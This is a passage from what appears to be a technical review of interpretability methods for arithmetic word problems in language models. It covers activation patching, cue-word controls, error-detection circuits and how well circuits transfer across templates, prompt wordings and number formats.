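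The early rise of 8 fits less well, because at layer 13 the copied state should not yet contain 5 and 3. Part of the rise may come from probability that the answer 4 has lost. Some information about the numbers may also arrive before the main transfer.

Patching at layer 15 may make the model mix the two sets of numbers. For sums of three numbers in Llama 3 8B, Mamidanna and colleagues found a head in layer 16 that attends mostly to the first number, and heads in layer 15 that attend to the second and third. If word problems use similar heads, a state copied after layer 15 could contain the 3 but not the 5, and the model would calculate 11 + 3 = 14. If the state contained only the 5, the model would calculate 5 + 7 = 12. Tracking the answers 12 and 14 would show whether the operands arrive together or one at a time.

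With the example numbers, a patch that transferred only the 3 and left the subtraction in place would also produce 8, because the model would calculate 11 − 3. This coincidence matters little for whole states, because the operation arrives before the numbers, but it could mislead an experimenter who patches single heads. Using 13 − 7 as the corrupted problem avoids it, since 13 − 3 is 10.

The evidence that the calculation happens at layer 18 comes from the separate patches of MLP outputs. The levelling off of 8 at that layer doesn't show this, because the copied state may contain only the numbers and the operation.

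### Letters in place of numbers

Cheng and colleagues also removed the numbers from the clean prompt. The clean problem might say that Emma has x apples and eats y of them, and the model's next token is "x", the start of "x − y". The corrupted problem is an ordinary one whose answer is 5 + 3 = 8. The copied state can't contain the number 5, the number 3 or a numerical result. If the model answers 2, it must therefore have applied the copied subtraction to the numbers in the corrupted problem.

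In Llama 3 8B, the probability of 2 rose from layer 13 and overtook that of 8 by layer 15, where it peaked, one layer later than in the experiment with numbers. A later peak is plausible because both problems use the same numbers, so those in the clean problem can't interfere with the calculation at layer 15. In later layers, both answers became less likely as the copied state made "x" increasingly likely. Copying multiplication or division into an addition problem also changed which answer was more likely.

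This result shows that the state contains information about the operator well before the model has to write it. The next token is "x" for both x + y and x − y, yet the middle layers already distinguish the two.

The researchers then checked whether the transfer depends on matching stories. In one condition, the two problems came from minimally different templates. In the other, they came from random templates, so a state from a story about seashells might go into a problem about stamps. The effects were nearly identical, and the researchers conclude that the representation of the operation doesn't depend on the template.

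This comparison rules out anything specific to one story, because a state that represented "eating apples" would be of little use in a problem about stamps. The comparison doesn't rule out features that most subtraction stories share and most addition stories lack, such as certain words.

### Words that reveal the operation

The appendix to Cheng and colleagues' paper lists four pairs of one-step templates for addition and subtraction. "More" appears in three of the four templates labelled as addition and in none of those labelled as subtraction. One two-step example that ends with a loss has the question "How many left?" A model could do well on such problems by associating "more" with addition and "left" with subtraction, without tracking what happens in the story.

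Programs for solving word problems used such cues long before language models. *The Gap of Semantic Parsing* (2018), a survey of these programs, gives "lose" as an example of a verb associated with subtraction. Several of the systems it covers used the verb closest to each number as an input. *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems* (2016) describes one of these systems and adds that in one-step problems the question contains cues to the operation.

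A state that makes a model add 11 and 7 works as an instruction to add, whether the model derived it from the story or from the word "more". Cheng and colleagues' cross-prompt results therefore still support the existence of such a state at layers 13 and 14. They are weaker evidence of how the model arrived at it, so "abstraction" may be too strong a word if a single keyword is enough.

The best control keeps the words and changes their roles. Verbs of transfer suit this well. *Robust Understanding of Word Problems with Extraneous Information* notes that "to give" combines two changes, since one person loses what another gets. *Mapping to Declarative Knowledge for Word Problem Solving* (2017) therefore determines the operation from the type of verb together with the people who take part in the transfer. This suggests the following pair:

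"Emma has 5 apples. Grace gives Emma 3 apples. How many apples does Emma have now?"

"Emma has 5 apples. Emma gives Grace 3 apples. How many apples does Emma have now?"

The answers are 8 and 2. Both problems use the same verb and question and differ only in the names before and after "gives". If both names are single tokens, the pair is token-aligned.

Comparisons let an experimenter vary the cue word and the operation separately. The next table shows four versions of the middle sentence in a problem that begins "Emma has 5 apples" and ends "How many apples does Grace have?"

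| Middle sentence | Cue word | Operation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace has 3 more apples than Emma. | more | 5 + 3 | 8 |
| Emma has 3 more apples than Grace. | more | 5 − 3 | 2 |
| Emma has 3 fewer apples than Grace. | fewer | 5 + 3 | 8 |
| Grace has 3 fewer apples than Emma. | fewer | 5 − 3 | 2 |

In the second and third problems, the cue word suggests the wrong operation. A model that relies on the cue will get both wrong, so its accuracy on them is already a useful test. If it gets them right, an experimenter can copy the state at the last position from the third problem into the second. The answer should change from 2 to 8 if that state carries the operation, but should stay at 2 if it carries only an association between "fewer" and subtraction.

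The answers to templates written by a language model also need checking. One of the printed pairs has its labels swapped. The template labelled as addition has someone save photos to a storage device and asks how much space remains, while the one labelled as subtraction adds storage. This error is harmless in an operation pair, because swapping the two answers reverses every logit difference and leaves the patching effect unchanged. In cross-prompt patching, though, if the clean and corrupted problems both came from this pair, the answer expected from a successful transfer would be the one the model already gives without a patch.

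### Where the operation is before it reaches the end

Many of the template pairs have their numbers in different positions, as in the "get more" and "give away" pair, so patching only the last position was a sensible choice. But this doesn't show where the model worked out the operation, since the information could take several routes from the verb to the last token. The table compares three of these routes, assuming in each case that the information reaches the last token at layer 13.

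| Route | Patching the verb | Patching the words in between |
|---|---|---|
| The last position reads the verb directly | Large effect up to layer 12, then almost none | Almost no effect |
| One later word, such as the second "apples", passes the information on | The effect disappears early | That word has a large effect until layer 12 |
| Several words hold copies | The effect shrinks early | Each word has a small effect, but patching them together has a large one |

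At the last position, all three routes look the same, with no effect before layer 13 and a large one soon after. With an aligned pair, the experimenter could distinguish them by patching every position from the verb to the end. A first step that takes less compute would be to compare patching the last token with patching all the earlier ones together, as Yan did for bare sums. This locates the layer at which the information moves, and the experimenter can then divide the earlier tokens into smaller groups.

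Even with a full map, a large effect at "buys" would be ambiguous. The model may have already turned the verb into an instruction to add, or the state may still just contain the word "buys", which later layers interpret. The two problems with "gives" help because the verb is the same token in both, so a patch at that position has no effect before the first layer. Any effect in later layers must come from information the model has added from earlier words, which could be the direction of the transfer or just the name of the giver.

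*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) shows, in a related task, that patching earlier positions can reveal a step that patching only the last position would miss. A Llama model has to work out which weekday comes a given number of days after another. At the last token, the number of days appears at layer 15 and the resulting weekday after about layer 18. The starting day never appears there on its own, because the number is already present when it arrives. But patching the starting day at its own token stops working after layers 15 to 17, which suggests that the model copies it to the last token in layer 18.

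No one seems to have published such a map for word problems that differ in a single verb. Merin's 12 templates are close to what it would need. Each has two versions, one with a phrase like "gave her 30 more stickers" and the other with "took 30 of her stickers". These phrases have the same number of words, but the number is the third word in the first phrase and the second word in the other, and only the first contains "more". Neither difference matters for Merin's purpose, which was to study the state just before the last digit of the answer.

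The model was Ouro-1.4B, which runs the same layers several times. Each problem had a second step that subtracted another number, c, so the full calculation was a + b − c or a − b − c. Merin asked whether the state contains the intermediate result, which the model never writes. A state that merely mixes a and b might reveal both a + b and a − b, whatever the problem requires, so the operation pair served as a control. After Merin removed what the three numbers and the answer could explain, the intermediate results accounted for these shares of the remaining variation:

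| Problem requires | Explained by a + b | Explained by a − b |
|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| a − b − c | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The state therefore follows the operation, but only slightly, and it is unclear whether the model uses this information. Replacing the part of the state that represents a + b in addition problems changed the answer's last digit as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. The test also can't show whether the model calculated the intermediate result first, because that result equals the final answer plus c.

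### Problems with an extra step

Qu and Gomes come closest to mapping earlier positions. They patched Llama 3.3 70B on their padded pairs, in which one problem needs an extra operation. When they replaced the states of the whole question in the harder problem with those from the simpler one, the effect on the final answer was complete up to about layer 22 but had fallen to 0.21 by layer 36. In their number pairs, the main drop came at layer 40, so here too the model seems to extract the operations from the question before the numbers.

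When Qu and Gomes patched the end of the written solution that lacks the extra step, the effect on the model's readiness to stop and answer rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36. Patching the attention output had its largest effect in the same layers. They conclude that the model has a plan of the required operations by layer 36. However, the patched state may only carry a signal that the solution is finished, which would raise the same score.

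In Qwen2.5 14B, Qu and Gomes place the end of operation planning at layer 31 and the arrival of the numbers at layer 37. Cheng and colleagues found the operation at layers 29 to 32 and the start of the calculation at layer 36 in the same model. The two studies used different problems and pairs, so their agreement is better evidence for the order of the steps than either result alone.

The pairs with an extra step don't completely isolate the operation. An extra calculation usually needs its own number, while the padding clause contains no digits, so the two problems will often differ in their operands too. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the drop comes earlier than it does for the number pairs. Replacing the entire question also can't show which word or clause matters.

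Qu and Gomes tested the role of these layers differently, by disabling attention heads. They chose 297 heads in layers 23 to 36 that affected whether the model used an irrelevant clause in its solution. With these heads disabled, the model solved 2% of the problems it had previously solved, compared with 98% when they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in other layers.

The kind of error changed too. In one problem, fog spreads across a city 42 miles wide and needs 398 minutes for each 3-mile stretch. With random heads disabled, the model chose the right operations but answered 5570 instead of 5572. With the selected heads disabled, it never multiplied and answered 398. Two annotators, who didn't know which heads were off, classified 91% of sampled failures as wrong or missing operations when the selected heads were disabled, compared with 10% when random heads were. Because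 the random heads came from other layers, the comparison doesn't show whether these particular heads matter or whether disabling any 297 heads in layers 23 to 36 would do the same. A control with random heads from the same layers would distinguish between these explanations.

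## Do the same components appear with other templates and other words?

Averaging over templates can hide a component that matters in only one of them. Bertolazzi and colleagues searched for a separate circuit in each of their eight templates, so their study of error detection shows how much a result depends on wording.

### Eight templates and a planted error

In their prompts, the model judges a written solution such as "Jane has 5 + 8 = 13 apples. So, she has 13 apples in total." To create a result error, the researchers replaced the 13 in the equation with another number from 10 to 19, such as 16. To create an answer error, they replaced the 13 in the last sentence.

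The clean prompts contain errors and the correct solutions serve as the corrupted prompts, because the behaviour to explain is error detection. Copying a state from the clean run into the corrupted run pushes the model towards calling a correct solution invalid.

Qwen2.5 1.5B, one of the four models, has 84,715 connections between components at every token position, far too many to patch one at a time. The researchers used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all these patches from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients:

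estimated effect = (clean state − corrupted state) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes with the state, measured in the corrupted run. If a state were a single number, 2 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted run, a gradient of 0.4 would give an estimated effect of (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Real states are vectors, so the method multiplies the difference in each entry by that entry's gradient and adds up the products. The estimate can be wrong because the gradient may change between the corrupted and the clean state.

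For each template, the researchers used 5,000 of the 6,000 pairs to rank the connections by the absolute value of this estimate. They started with the top 100 connections and added more in small steps until the circuit reproduced 99% to 101% of the full model's logit difference on the remaining 1,000 pairs. The table gives the sizes of the smallest and largest circuits among the eight templates. The last column is for pairs about computing the sum, discussed below.

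| Model | Result error | Answer error | Computing the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 142 to 721 | 101 to 208 | 100 to 300 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 102 to 340 | 100 to 323 | 100 to 122 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 180 to 443 | 200 to 561 | 100 to 180 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 285 to 886 | 422 to 683 | 120 to 240 |

The circuits for result errors in Qwen2.5 1.5B differ in size by a factor of five across templates, although the task is the same. The template alone doesn't explain this, because the one that begins "[person] possesses [number] [object] at first" has the smallest result-error circuit in Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 142 connections, and the largest in Llama, with 443.

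### Combining the eight circuits

To compare the circuits, the researchers had to match positions across templates of different lengths. They gave tokens with the same role a shared label, much as Haklay and colleagues label spans. The labels include "equals sign", "first digit of the result" and "second digit of the final answer".

They then calculated how widely the templates share each connection e:

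share(e) = number of template circuits that contain e / 8

A soft intersection keeps every connection that appears in at least a chosen fraction of the eight templates' circuits. A threshold of 1/8 keeps every connection found in any of the circuits, and a threshold of 8/8 keeps only those found in all eight.

For answer errors in Qwen2.5 1.5B, the strict intersection contains 53 connections, which alone give an average faithfulness of about 100%. Even the smallest template circuit has 101 connections, so almost half of it was unnecessary. The search started at 100 connections, so it could not have found a circuit of 53. Some of the apparent differences between templates may therefore be surplus connections that happened to rank highly.

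For result errors, the researchers chose a threshold of 5/8, which leaves 245 connections and again gives a faithfulness of about 100%. Not every template needs all of these connections. One template's own circuit has only 142, so it lacks at least 103 of the 245.

The two shared circuits have 49 connections in common. On their own, these connections reproduce about 80% of the model's behaviour on both kinds of error, which suggests that Qwen2.5 1.5B detects both in much the same way.

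The faithfulness scores were measured on the same eight templates used to find the connections. Building the shared circuit from seven templates and testing it on the eighth would show whether it works with new wording. The templates are also most similar at the positions where the circuits are. Most of the important connections are at the final answer, with others at the last token of the prompt, and every template has an equation, a sentence that repeats the result, and the same closing phrase. The stories vary more, but detecting that 13 and 16 differ hardly requires them.

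### Agreement instead of arithmetic

The circuits for computing the sum, found with pairs such as "5 + 8 =" and "3 + 9 =", are mostly in higher layers, while the circuits for detecting errors are concentrated in middle layers. The researchers conclude that the models check a solution before they have finished computing the sum.

The two sets of layers alone don't prove this. In an error pair, everything up to and including the equals sign is the same in both prompts, so patching there has no effect. Even if the model calculated 13 at the equals sign and later compared it with the written 16, the error pairs could not reveal the components that did the calculation.

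Better evidence comes from prompts with the same error in both the equation and the final answer, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." A model that recalculates the sum should still detect the error. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model correctly judged both the faulty and the error-free solution.

| Model | Result error | Answer error | Same error in both places |
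|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

The model that is best at finding a single error almost never finds a repeated one. It seems to check whether the two numbers agree rather than whether 5 + 8 is 13.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads that fit this explanation and called them consistency heads. One, in layer 12 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, attends strongly from a digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the result if the two match. All the results are between 10 and 19, so the first digits always match and an error can only appear in the second. When the researchers gave six such heads the attention pattern from a prompt with a result error, amplified about threefold, the model became much better at rejecting repeated errors. This shows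 that the heads influence the verdict, but the amplification makes it hard to say how much they normally contribute.

Another experiment supports the idea that the correct sum becomes available too late. The researchers took the state from layer 22 at the result's first digit, where a simple classifier can read the correct sum, and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Qwen2.5 1.5B then detected repeated errors about 81 percentage points more often. The gain in Llama was smaller.

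All eight templates allow the same shortcut, so a circuit for the shortcut works in all of them. Finding the same components across templates therefore can't show that a model solves the problem as intended, and testing that required a new kind of pair.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Disagreement between templates can also mislead, as the 75 copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues show. In the copying task, a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should continue with D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands and a frequency-weighted mixture, and ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models.

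The next table shows the overlap between two circuits, calculated as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. To see how the connections that differ affect accuracy, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one, and recorded the gain in accuracy.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
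|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found under different conditions share just over a third of their connections. Circuits from repeated searches with equally common words share only slightly more.

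Redundancy would explain why such different circuits work equally well. If either of two heads is enough on its own, a search that removes one first has to keep the other. A small difference in the inputs can decide which one it keeps, even though the model works in the same way each time.

This also makes strict intersections risky. In Pythia 1.4B, connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered almost all of it. If four word-problem templates yield A and four yield B, a strict intersection would contain neither.

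### Would the method notice a real difference?

The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one opening token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and give a word from a memorised table. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of those seven, disabling the attention heads in the layers after the first impaired only copying, and disabling the MLPs in those layers impaired only the memorised rule, so the two rules used different components in these six models.

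The same search then gave a very different result. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

The frequency result covers a narrow range of tasks and models. The main task is copying, and the largest model has 1.4 billion parameters. A smaller experiment on choosing "is" or "are" also found circuits that differed but worked across frequencies. Neither task involves arithmetic or a story.

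The researchers also kept or removed each connection at all positions together. If rare words used a connection at position 3 and common words used it at position 17, the two circuits would look the same and transfer perfectly. Word problems from different templates are especially likely to use the same connection at different positions, so they need position labels like those of Bertolazzi and colleagues.

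### What common names leave out

Single-token names are mostly common ones, so a circuit found with them might not work for rarer names. The copying experiments are fairly reassuring about this, but in Pythia 1.4B, circuits found with common words reached only 72% accuracy on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words reached 92% on common ones. The circuits for rarer words were slightly larger, which could explain the gap. In the "is" or "are" task, however, circuits found with common words transferred better in four of the five models.

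These words were all single tokens, and none were capitalised names, so Bayat Makou and colleagues can't say whether a circuit found with "Emma" works for a name that the tokenizer splits. The copying task also requires the model to output one of the words, whereas the name in a word problem shouldn't affect the answer. The frequency of the numbers may matter more. The researchers cite earlier work in which models calculated more accurately with numbers common in their training data.

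An experimenter can check both by finding the components using problems with common names and numbers, then testing those components on problems with the rarest names and numbers that are still single tokens.

### How much change is normal?

Circuits vary even when the template stays the same, so the overlap between templates is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a baseline for prompts that ask a model to rate text. In one task with Qwen2.5 7B, circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65% to 70% of their connections. Circuits from the original and reworded instructions overlapped by 75%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than using different data did. In one case, rewording the instruction and also renaming the prompt's field labels reduced the overlap to between 39% and 56%, depending on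 the size of the circuit.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) likewise found that circuits were more stable when prompts were paraphrased, with an average overlap of 0.80, than when the data was randomly resampled. For single prompts, *Query Circuits* (2025) gives an example where the search found no faithful circuit on the original prompt but succeeded on paraphrases. A poor circuit for one template may therefore result from a failure of the search.

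*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds larger differences. It concludes that different templates activate distinct circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and recommends a separate search for each template. These findings are compatible if some changes of wording affect which components a model uses and others don't.

### Families of prompts

Whether a change to the prompt affects the circuit can depend on the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a circuit for each prompt in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. The prompts varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the correct name came first or second, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia 160M, the circuits formed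 many smaller groups that followed the wording. Bayat Makou and colleagues call such groups prompt families.

The same component can also use different information for the same task. One head in GPT-2 small copies the correct name whether it comes first or second. If that name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head relies on a signal that marks "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. If it comes first, this signal can't work, and the head uses more general cues about the structure of the sentence. A list of important heads would include this head in both cases but wouldn't show the difference. The descriptions of the signals come from a language model, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

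Word problems allow a similar change of order. "Emma has 5 apples. She buys 3 apples" puts the starting number first, while "Emma buys 3 apples. She already had 5 apples" puts it last. A set of templates should include both orders, with separate results for each, because an average could mix two families.

Arithmetic problems without a story also fall into such groups. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. Sun ranked more than 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B by their importance to each subtask, then compared the rankings. Treating two subtasks as equivalent if their rankings correlated at 0.6 or higher produced about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from problems with a longer second number, and swapping the two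 lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

A good adder should treat 12345 + 67 and 67 + 12345 alike, so the difference in accuracy gives some support for dividing the subtasks into these families. However, the number of families depends on the correlation cut-off, and at 0.4 all 64 subtasks form one family. Sun also accepts that different circuits may carry out the same algorithm, and did not test whether the components from one family work in another.

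### From digits to words

A model may also not use a circuit on a template because it can't solve problems written that way. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums and differences in digits and in words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". The median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish words and 6.8% with Italian words.

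The researchers used operation pairs, such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =", and selected the 1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effects at the last position. The neurons found with digits had an overlap of only 0.145 with those found in English, and even less with those found in the other languages. They then patched the neurons found with digits into the problems written in words. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, the more a patch restored the model's original preference, the more likely the model was to have solved that problem.

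So the neurons for digits contribute to problems written in words, mainly those the model gets right. When an easy template is compared with a hard one, low overlap may reflect only the difference in accuracy. Keeping only problems that the model solves in both templates makes the comparison fairer. When de Varda and colleagues matched accuracy across formats in Llama 3.1 8B, neurons found in any format helped predict which problems the model would solve in every other format.

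### Applying one template's components to another

The most direct test is to take the components found with one template and see how well they work in another. Rai and colleagues define the loss as

shortfall = faithfulness of the template's own circuit − faithfulness of the borrowed circuit

with both circuits tested on the same prompts. They count a transfer as failed only if the shortfall is larger than the variation they get from resampling the data. If it fails in both directions, the two kinds of prompt may rely on different mechanisms.

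In this invented example, each row is a circuit from one template, and each column is the template used to test it. Resampling alone changes the scores by up to 0.06.

| Circuit from | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Tested on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Template B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Template C | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Template D | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

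The circuits from templates A and B are interchangeable, even if they share few connections. C's circuit works on A and B, but their circuits fail on C, so C probably needs something extra, such as components that handle a distractor. D's circuit fails on every other template, and their circuits fail on D, so D is the best candidate for a separate mechanism.

Rai and colleagues found seven pairs of task variants whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction. Most involved choosing the right name or keeping track of which item belongs to whom, and none involved arithmetic. The circuits in these seven pairs had overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48. The copying circuits in Pythia 1.4B had similar overlaps but transferred well, so measuring overlap can't replace testing transfer. Word problems often combine arithmetic with keeping track of owners, so transfer could fail for them even if it works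 for bare sums.

The test has to use exactly the connections that the search selected. Keeping every connection that leaves a selected component can make a poor circuit look good. In the copying task, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

Experimenters who patch whole heads can do a simpler version. They choose, say, the ten heads with the largest effects in the "buys" and "eats" template, patch all ten at once in a "finds" and "loses" template, and compare the effect with that of patching the second template's own top ten heads and with that of patching ten random heads.

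Even a successful transfer shows only that the same components matter. Kadu and colleagues stress that the set of components in a circuit doesn't determine the function they compute. Copying states between templates tests more directly whether the components carry the same information. Cheng and colleagues did this with whole states at the last position and found that randomly matched stories worked about as well as closely matched ones. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar result for verb agreement, except that states from the simplest template did not work as well in the other templates, although states from those templates worked in the simplest one.

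Naganna and colleagues designed useful controls for such a test, using equations, word problems and code. They take numbers that a model handles correctly in one format but not in another, and copy the activity of selected neurons from the successful run into the failed one. They compare this with two control patches like those described earlier, one that copies from a problem with different numbers and one that patches the same number of randomly chosen neurons.
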